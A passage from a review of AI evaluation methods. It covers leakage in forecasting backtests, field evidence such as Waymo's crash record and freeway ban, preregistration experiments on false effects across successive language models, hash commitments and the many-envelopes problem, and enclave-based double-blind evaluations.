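The scores may still overstate the systems' ability. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, Tian and colleagues kept only tasks that a reader of the earlier papers could have worked out. That is reasonable, but they chose the tasks after the later papers had appeared. A research group making a real decision cannot leave out unforeseeable developments, because it does not yet know which ones they will be.

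### How the answers get in

#### Through training

Limiting the evidence by date does not remove what a model learned in training. When Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, on questions from October 2025, it appeared to use knowledge of later events. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* compares language models to human traders, whom nobody backtests because they cannot forget what happened. A backtest of a current model can therefore cover only the months since its training cutoff, and a set of questions becomes unusable for newer models trained on later data.

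A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ran to November 2023, a month after its official cutoff. The model then gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, although it may have guessed from earlier reports. The researchers recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or, to be safe, using only events after the model's release.

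Even a faint trace of an outcome in a model's training data can distort its score. Suppose that without this leakage a model would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If the leakage moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that in general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the original error. An audit like ForeSci's, which looks for names that should be absent from the model's training data, would miss a shift of this kind.

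Evaluators often check for memorized outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the models did better on the earlier half, which is the usual sign of leakage, although none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. The scores differed because models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information becomes outdated.

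Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to detect leakage. One is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, since error should rise gradually without leakage. The other is to compare the model with one that cannot have seen the answers. Using these methods, they found a clear sign of leakage in one leading model. Five others had also done better on questions from before their cutoff, but they showed no significant leakage at the dates tested. The risk of leakage through training therefore needs to be measured, but it does not justify discarding every backtest.

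#### Through search

Most forecasting systems search the web, and many evaluators have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

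One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database first published in 2017, whose owners kept adding launches until 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that had a link to a related story about a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. A page can also reveal the answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war.

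El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions for which they already knew that a page revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the model scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With only the pages that leaked major information, it scored 0.108. The distortion in an ordinary backtest is probably smaller, because the experiment used only questions with a known leak and a normal search mixes leaking pages with many clean ones.

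Search results can reveal later events even when they include no later pages, because the ranking of older pages reflects what has happened since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. Wang and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's saved pages have a version of this problem, because the company ranks them with today's Google.

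Wang and colleagues built an archive of about 20 million captures of news pages and ranked them using only documents from before the cutoff, 1 July 2026. They also added live web search, with a language model checking each page for information from after the cutoff. The model was given neither the question nor the outcome, and it withheld 16% of the pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found later information in 14 that had passed the first check. Adding web search to the archive did not significantly change any model's accuracy, so the later information that the check missed probably had little effect.

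For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while 150 prediction-market questions were still open, so they did not have to reconstruct the past. They queried four search services every two days and kept the rankings as well as the results. After the markets settled, they could replay the saved results to any model released before the questions opened. When they repeated the same searches after settlement, even with date filters, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. With the saved results, switching the search service could change a model's Brier score by 0.043, more than the spread between the models they tested.

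This method loses some of the speed that makes backtests attractive. Someone has to choose the questions and collect the pages before the events, and the first scores have to wait for the outcomes, though later runs can be scored immediately. Wang and colleagues can instead build a test for any past date that their archive covers, but they have to trust their page checker.

#### Through the choice of questions

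An evaluator who picks questions today knows which ones already have answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. A system that recognizes it is being backtested in 2025 can therefore deduce the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set had resolved early in this way.

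Questions written from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One data set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from this set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

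The remedy is to choose questions using only what people knew at the cutoff. Wang and colleagues took events from calendars published before 1 July 2026 and set the thresholds by a fixed rule. One question is whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. They admit, however, that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

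| How the answer gets in | Does a date filter on search stop it? | What works better |
|---|---|---|
| A page published later, with the correct date | Yes | |
| An older page with later edits, a newer sidebar or a wrong date | No | Copies saved before the cutoff |
| A ranking that reflects later events | No | A ranking built from older documents, or results saved at the time |
| The model's training data | No | Events after the model's release |
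| Questions chosen with the outcome in view | No | Questions drawn from calendars and news of the time |

### Competitions with hidden or later answers

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, doubt that any published benchmark can stay clean. They argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked as soon as someone puts it online or sends it over a network to a model. They would give up tests that anyone can rerun to get results that people can trust. They recommend AI competitions instead, but they have an interest in that recommendation because they wrote the paper at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts such competitions.

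In a competition, hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same new task at once, which keeps the comparison fair without reusing old questions. Some organisers write new problems and keep them secret, as mathematicians did for the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Others use questions whose answers do not yet exist when teams submit their entries. In CAFA 5, a biology competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. For the Konwinski Prize, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime.

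Waiting for the answers ensures that a system cannot have memorised them, but a badly prepared file can still reveal them. In a competition to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer and left the timestamps on, so entrants could use these to predict the answers. Test questions are also harder to keep secret with commercial models. Kaggle can run a submitted model on its own machines without a network connection, but evaluators have to send the questions to the developer's servers if the model stays there. Competitions are also poorly suited to development, because a team that improves its system after the deadline cannot repeat the test under the same conditions.

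### Forecasting what researchers study next

To test research ideas, Li and colleagues ran 21 set-ups on the same 624 combinations of topic and cutoff date. When GPT-4.1 worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 75.6% of cases, compared with 48.7% when it worked from up to 20 abstracts. With the summary, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B reached 95.4%.

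That figure may be partly due to vague ideas. A language model that saw only the ideas, and no later papers, rated a sample of them for breadth on a scale from 0 to 12. Qwen's ideas averaged 6.5 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across the sample, 40.6% of the broadest ideas had a match, compared with 20.5% of the narrowest. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from breadth.

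They write that a prospective version would freeze the forecasts before anyone collected the papers used to score them. This would remove the risk that the models had seen those papers in training. A vague idea could still match many papers, so the evaluators would also have to fix in advance how specific an idea must be. Run prospectively, the twelve monthly rounds would have taken fifteen months, from July 2024 to September 2025, and each could have included only models that existed when it began.

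## The case for measuring systems in use

Backtests and forecasting contests score a system's output. Researchers who favour measuring systems in use object that much of the harm or benefit comes when people act on the output in settings that keep changing.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give several reasons why tests before launch miss important failures. A product usually combines several models with data feeds and other software, and the fault may lie in how they fit together. The incoming data may drift from the data the developers tested on. Users also adapt to a system and find new uses for it, as they did with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, which users quickly taught to post abuse. Companies can also design a product to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleanly only under test conditions.

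Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a system after launch. The auditors state a constraint, use live data to estimate the risk that the system breaks it, and step in when that risk gets too high. For example, the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of one group and 36% of another at launch, a ratio of 0.9. A year later the applicants have changed and the rates are 40% and 30%, a ratio of 0.75. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the auditor cannot tell whether the tool breaks the rule. With 10,000 in each group, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.78, all below 0.8, so the auditor can tell that it does. Vadlamani and colleagues admit that researchers have few safety constraints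 as definite as this one.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, focus more on the users. They describe FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans to test commercial AI systems with thousands of people. Waters uses the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool. Benchmarks remove this variety as noise, but Schwartz and Waters think it often decides whether a deployment succeeds. They cite a workplace study in which staff with AI tools took on more tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented, which no test of the model alone would have shown.

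FRAME plans to run each scenario twice. In one run, recruited participants work through a task as they normally would, and the system logs whether they use the AI's advice, override it or go back to their old method. In the other, a script gives the chatbot the same task with no person involved. Human reviewers and a language model then label both sets of records using the same scoring guide. A transport company could use the comparison to learn which steps in routing and customer notices still need a dispatcher.

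FRAME has published a design but no results. Its participants would work on substitute tasks in a test environment, and a dispatcher with real passengers waiting may behave differently. The design is compatible with a frozen assessment, since the organisers have to write the scenarios and scoring guides before anyone takes part. But they do not plan to set a pass mark, because they want to describe how people use a system and leave the judgment to those who deploy it.

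### When the model behind the product changes

Even if the users and the setting stay the same, a test result becomes out of date once the provider replaces the model, as the retailer's provider might.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic evaluations trail the strongest models. They registered their plan and then searched a database of research papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model sorted the 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task, such as medical diagnosis or legal work. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.

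The median paper trailed by 10.45 points, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, was still the most common choice. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

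The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84, roughly the gap a reader faces on publication day. Among the 746 papers with a usable test date and a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

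Slow publishing is one possible cause, and researchers' choice of models is another. In 4,014 papers, they used a weaker model when a stronger one of the same family and about the same age was already available. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

The audit is itself a good example of registration. Gringras and Salahshoor had predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would trail further than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20, and they reported that the prediction had failed. They also disclosed that they had used a cheaper language model than the one named in their plan.

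Evaluators can account for changes in a model by running the same test on every new version, but this doesn't account for changes in how people use it. For example, a test built from last year's requests will not show that customers have since learned which phrases get them a refund.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the best-known evidence from a system in use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 such crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate.

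The result depends on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate. The company's researchers started with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counts where the cars operate, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and the mileage covers all of them. They also raised the human rate because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own to the federal government. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

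The comparison is with all human driving in those places, including driving by people who are drunk or tired. It therefore shows the effect of replacing average driving, but not whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day.

Waymo did the analysis and gains from a good result, but it publishes the mileage and crash lists so that others can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It read the description of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles,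 and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where, as Collision Repair Mag points out, the data covered only about 555,000 miles.

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's self-driving cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the state had already restricted the service after similar incidents in May, and that the company had taken corrective steps. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. It then paused freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its operating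 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. The figure is also poor at revealing new faults on city streets, because it pools every software release. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate over its first 5 million miles, it would add three or four crashes to about 180, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

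The incidents suggest that some failures appear only in use. Waymo checks each release against acceptance criteria before its cars carry passengers, and it describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation" of that process. Those checks did not prevent the repeated entries into construction zones. However, the count of three entries does not give a rate that can be compared with human drivers. An analyst would also need to know how many closures the cars and human drivers each encountered, and police crash records do not include that. The regulator could reasonably act without such a comparison because the fault had returned after an attempt to fix it.

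### Deciding what to record before launch

Evidence from use is open to the same selective reading as any other evidence if nobody has fixed the criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both can be true of the same data, as these invented figures show:

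| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk but did not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 13% |

Someone has to settle this dispute by deciding which kind of error matters for the decision, since more monitoring would not settle it. Ideally, they would do this before seeing which choice favours the tool.

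Missing data can be a worse problem than an unsettled criterion, because people can still debate a criterion later. Lin, Guo and colleagues warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that records of a system's exposure, meaning its opportunities to fail, may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start. Suppose the retailer records only complaints about its agent, with 40 in January and 60 in February. If the agent handled 20,000 conversations in January and 40,000 in February, the complaint rate fell from 2 to 1.5 per thousand. Without the conversation counts, the retailer would think the agent had got worse. If it did not record the model version either, it could not tell whether a mid-February update had made a difference.

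Driverless cars offer a real example. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that people would probably have reported to the police. Neither company published its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars crashed per mile. For test cars, California used to collect both the mileage and the number of times the automation disengaged. But companies chose their own routes and testing strategies, and the state's motor vehicle department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

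Lin and colleagues propose that developers and regulators agree on an "evaluation contract" before launch. They start from the claim that somebody will later want to make and work back to the data it requires. Applied to construction closures, such a contract might look like this (the entries are invented):

| To settle before launch | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars enter closed lanes no more often than human drivers do |
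| Outcome | Any entry into a closed lane, whether or not there is a crash |
| Exposure | Every closure a car comes upon, including those it handles correctly |
| Conditions | Freeways only, with results by software version and by day and night |
| Recording | The same roadside cameras for the cars and for human drivers |
| Access | An outside auditor can check the company's logs |

The last entry reflects a difficulty that Lin and colleagues see in Waymo's own analysis. The people with the best data usually work for the company and may also choose the definitions and the comparison group. Excluding them would often make a serious evaluation impossible, so Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and outside replication.

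Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a deployed system. It does not require a pass mark or a dated registration, although a developer could add both by depositing the contract as a PREP-Eval plan. Without these requirements, a company could collect the right data and still decide afterwards how much better than human drivers its cars had to be.

Waymo has partly fixed its comparisons in advance. It says it publishes its human benchmarks and methods first, then makes each comparison once it estimates that its cars have driven enough miles to detect a difference. It has already published a benchmark for fatal crashes, but 271 million miles are still too few for that comparison. The company reserves the right to revise its methods as the research develops, so when it reports on fatal crashes, readers should check whether it used the benchmark it published beforehand.

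## Does committing in advance stop evaluators from choosing their results?

Commitments such as Waymo's benchmark for fatal crashes are worth making only if they change what evaluators report. PREP-Eval's worked cases did not test whether they do, but Thomas and colleagues did in their experiment, which tried registered set-ups on the next language model released.

### False effects on the next model

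In both tasks, an imaginary researcher keeps adjusting a language model's instructions until the model gives the finding the researcher wants. In the review task, the researcher wants the model to label many of 100 human-written peer reviews as AI-written. In the diet task, the model reads what each of 100 people ate on two consecutive days and says which day had fewer calories. The researcher claims to have treated these people between the two days and wants the model to pick the second day. But they received no treatment, and the second day had fewer calories in 49% of cases.

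Some of the eleven set-ups used loaded wording, such as describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might choose healthier food. Others changed only the randomness of the answers or the number of cases in each prompt. In the diet task, a set-up produced a false effect if at least 53% of the valid answers were "Day 2". The threshold in the review task was 3%. The team ran the set-ups on 14 models released before it registered its plan and on six released afterwards. For every false effect, it checked whether the same set-up produced one on the next model.

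| | False effects | Did not recur on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review task, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Diet task, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | 49% to 97% |

The preregistered run compares GPT-5.4 with Grok 4.20, and its seven cases are also counted in the two rows above. Thomas and colleagues give no confidence interval for the share of false effects stopped in this run, but the Wilson formula they use elsewhere gives 49% to 97%. That interval is probably too narrow, because all seven cases use the same two models and most use the same data. Taken alone, this run is compatible with the protocol stopping anywhere from about half of false effects to nearly all of them.

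A researcher might try to get around advance commitment by choosing which set-up to register. Thomas and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, registering either the set-up with the highest value on the latest model or the one that had produced false effects most often so far. At least 60% of the false effects still failed to recur. When only one company's models were eligible, at least 50% failed to recur, though this result is based on small numbers.

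A protocol could also stop false effects by suppressing every effect, including real ones. To check for this, the team resampled the diet data so that the second day really was lighter for 55% of people, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. It then compared how often an effect found on one model reappeared on the next model with how often it reappeared when the same model repeated the task on resampled data. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect strength, so changing models did not detectably reduce the power to find real effects, although overlapping intervals can hide a small loss.

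A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and late May 2026 would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model. Waiting without registering would have achieved little, because four of the six later models still produced a false effect under at least one set-up, and a researcher free to search the set-ups would have found it.

### How much of this was chance?

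The threshold in the diet task is low. A model that answers at random, with a 50% chance of choosing the second day, will choose it at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of runs. Many of the 44 false effects were therefore probably luck, and would also have disappeared if the researcher had tested the same model on another 100 people.

The paper's full results support this reading. Of 184 valid results in the diet task, 44 (24%) crossed the bar. After a crossing, the same set-up crossed again on the next model in 12 of 44 cases (27%). So a set-up that had just produced a false effect was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model. In the preregistered run, one of the six set-ups that had crossed on GPT-5.4 also crossed on Grok 4.20, as did two of the five that had not.

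Two of the eleven set-ups use the same prompt and a temperature of zero, at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. They differ only in a setting that should have no effect at that temperature. Yet for four of the 18 models with valid results, one set-up crossed the threshold and the other did not.

Chance may not explain everything. The set-up that gave the model a few labelled examples crossed on eight models, and after five of those it crossed again on the next model. It may therefore have had a real bias that persisted from one model to another, which registration would not remove.

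Luck should matter less at stricter bars, and Thomas and colleagues report that their result holds there. Counting the diet results at each bar gives these figures:

| Bar for a false effect | Chance of reaching it if the true rate is 50% | Results that reached it | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 31% | 44 of 184 | 32 of 44 |
| 55% | 18% | 19 of 184 | 16 of 19 |
| 57% | 10% | 7 of 184 | 7 of 7 |
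| 59% | 4% | 2 of 184 | 2 of 2 |

The share of results that failed to recur rises with the bar, but chance would produce the same pattern, since a high bar is harder to clear twice by luck. The 59% bar corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. Only two results reached it, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, so the diet task offers almost no evidence about p-hacking at the level most journals use.

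Luck explains less of the results in the review task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled between 11% and 13% of the human reviews as AI-written in all three set-ups that put ten reviews in one prompt. The next models to give valid answers labelled none of them as AI-written. This looks like a quirk of one model, which the protocol is meant to filter out. None of the nine results of 5% or more in this task recurred.

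The experiment therefore supports committing in advance more strongly than it supports the theory that tuned prompts rarely transfer between models. P-hackers collect lucky results. In the diet task, a researcher who could search freely would have found a false effect on 15 of the 18 models. One who had to register a set-up that had worked on the previous model would have kept the false effect 27% of the time. That is still far too often, because a lax test remains lax when it is registered in advance. A researcher who can collect new data could get the same protection by registering a plan and testing the same model again. The next-model protocol is most useful when no more data can be collected.

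### What a hash proves

Thomas and colleagues deposited their plan with AsPredicted, a registry that dates each entry. Evaluators who want to keep a plan private, or who don't want to rely on a registry, can publish a hash of the plan instead.

An evaluator can publish a hash of the plan before a test and the plan itself afterwards. A hash is a code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code from a file of any length. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as the first, so any reader can check that the plan hasn't changed by recomputing its code and comparing it with the published one.

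Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the two properties it needs. It must be *binding*, so that nobody can later pass off a different text as the original, and *hiding*, so that the code reveals nothing about the text. A plain hash does not hide a short prediction, because if the file contains only "pass" or "fail", a reader can hash both words and see which code matches. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the standard remedy of adding a secret random number to the text before hashing it.

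The code contains no date, so somebody else has to supply one. A time-stamping service can sign the code together with the current time, or the evaluator can enter the code in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The code and the date together prove that this exact text existed by then.

An evaluator with a valid hash and timestamp may still have run the test before writing the plan. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on Monday and gets 87%. On Tuesday it seals a plan with a pass mark of 85%, and on Wednesday it runs the test again and reports this as the first run. Evaluators cannot do this if the outcome is still in the future when they seal the plan. For example, someone outside xAI, which makes Grok, could not have tested Grok 4.20 a week before its release, though xAI could have.

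*MemStrata* (2026), a study of AI memory systems, warns that hashes and signatures do not stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a run or picking favourable results outside the official test software. The same limit applies to records of how people worked. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), two reviewers who could not see the experimental conditions agreed on all 96 records they judged. The evidence that they worked independently and without AI is in private files. Hashes would reveal any later change to those files, but readers have to take the researchers' word that they were true when written.

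### The many-envelopes problem

A dated hash also does not prove that its owner sealed only one prediction. Suppose a consultant wants to be known for forecasting benchmark scores. Before a new model comes out, the consultant writes 41 files, each predicting a different whole-number score from 50% to 90%, and has every file hashed and timestamped. The model scores 73%, so the consultant publishes the file predicting 73% and deletes the other 40. The published file matches its hash and the timestamp predates the model's release, so the consultant looks like a very skilled forecaster.

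The same trick works against the next-model protocol, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who had privately registered all seven set-ups that worked on GPT-5.4 would have had one success to publish after Grok 4.20 came out. If each registered set-up has a 27% chance of working again and the outcomes are independent, a researcher who registers five of them has about an 80% chance of at least one success.

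A public registry remedies this by letting readers see how many plans a person has sealed and eventually read them all. Among existing registries, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. Thomas and colleagues suggest a registry for every preregistered analysis that uses a language model. Someone determined to cheat could still register under several names or use several registries, so readers would need to know which registry an honest evaluator in the field was expected to use.

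Evaluators can also count every attempt against a fixed error budget. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI research agents that sets this budget in advance. Every audit that starts uses up part of it, even if nobody finishes the audit. For example, a laboratory with a 5% budget that uses 1% on each audit gets five attempts. Across all five, an agent with no real discovery has at most a 5% chance of passing at least once. This works only if the auditor knows about every attempt, so the budget needs a registry too.

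### Tying the run to the plan

PRML, a format from the small Estonian company Falsify, is meant to make pass marks checkable. According to the developer's appeal on Manifund, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a file called a manifest before a run. Software hashes the manifest and obtains a timestamp from an independent authority. After the run, anyone can check the receipt with a program on their own computer, which returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. The developer claims only that the receipt proves the pass mark was set before the run, not that the result is correct.

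Even that guarantee is incomplete, because PRML can show that a manifest existed on a certain date but has no standard way to link it to evidence from the run that followed. Creating a standard way to do this is the largest item in the developer's $30,000 plan.

Few evaluators have asked for such a tool. The developer read all 29 case studies that Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox published in 2025 and 2026. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of the case studies. The other 26 have no published criterion that could be dated. The developer also cites *Evaluation Cards*, which found its preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks.

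One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may satisfy a client who has seen the plan. It does not help a regulator or customer who reads the report a year later, but they may not care enough to demand a receipt. The developer will stop all work except maintenance unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML receipt, pays for work that uses one, or builds the format into other evaluation software. The appeal originally set a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by other software. The developer posted a correction, so readers can see that the new test has a later deadline and is easier to pass.

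Some teams use software to enforce the plan. In *Hard to Fool* (2026), a language model proposes financial trading strategies and ordinary code evaluates them. The system records every event in a ledger, and each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain and halts the work. For data that don't exist yet, the team locks in both the plan and the code that will compute the verdict. The software will not run until the data arrive, and it evaluates each plan only once. An owner could still discard the whole ledger and start another, unless an outsider holds a copy of the original ledger's latest hash.

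*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) fixes even more in advance. Its manifest lists the hash of every file that affects a verdict, the version of every software library, and the rule for which defects may count, so that nobody can reword the rule after seeing a result. The paper says others must be able to verify a freeze, because an assertion that one took place is worth little.

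Enforcing an advance commitment does not make the measurement itself sound, as Otterson (2026) found in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*. The study planted small defects in software and counted how many of them AI-written tests caught. Otterson also tested whether a second AI model would catch more of the defects the first had missed if it came from a different company. Otterson froze the hypotheses and success criteria before any paid run and used software to enforce the freeze. An early analysis still found a difference between the companies' models with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which would normally rule out chance.

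The difference came almost entirely from a limit on the length of replies, which had silently cut off the wordier model. A hostile review of the finished analysis found the error, and the corrected experiment showed no significant difference. Another AI model then reviewed the manuscript and found that the comparison was still unfair, because each arm of the experiment had started from a different set of tests. Otterson published a new plan before writing the software to carry it out, and gave every arm the same starting point. This time the model from the other company caught 18 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 4 to 35, though most of the gap came from a single run. The frozen plan made it easy to see what had changed between the two experiments, but finding the faults required critical review.

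### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An outside critic usually has to send test questions to the developer's servers, where they may end up in the next model's training data. Otherwise the developer has to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which it has spent heavily to produce. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need protection. Isaac and colleagues tried to provide it in the pilot they announced in August 2026.

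*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes running the test in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the data centre cannot read it. No code runs until both the developer and the evaluator have approved it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor, which uses the key to sign a hash of all the software it is running. Both parties check this hash against the software they agreed to before the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions.

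Because its code may contain trade secrets, each party can black out parts of it, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can accept code it cannot read, knowing that the code cannot leak the questions.

Two organisations used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used unreleased safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in the local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, in which the partners used only public material. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

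The pilot did not fully meet its design. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI accepted that some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not covered by the approved list. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the owner of the data centre, but here that owner, Google, had also made the model under test. AVERI was still far better protected than if it had sent its questions through Google's ordinary interface, but part of that protection depended on trusting Google.

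This kind of secrecy prevents contamination but not selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the laboratory as Meta. If the 27 versions had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best score about two standard errors too high. Meta could have run all 27 in enclaves and still published only the best score. The partners in Google's pilot released no score, and AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report.

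The same hardware could help prevent selective reporting if somebody published what it records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. When an agency adopts its policy, it would enter the hashes of its approved model, scoring guide and prompt in a public log. At each run, the chip would sign a record of what it had loaded, and an outside verifier would check that record against the log. This would link the plan to the run, which PRML does not do. It would also be hard for an agency or developer to hide 26 runs if it had to log every one.

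### Who chooses the test

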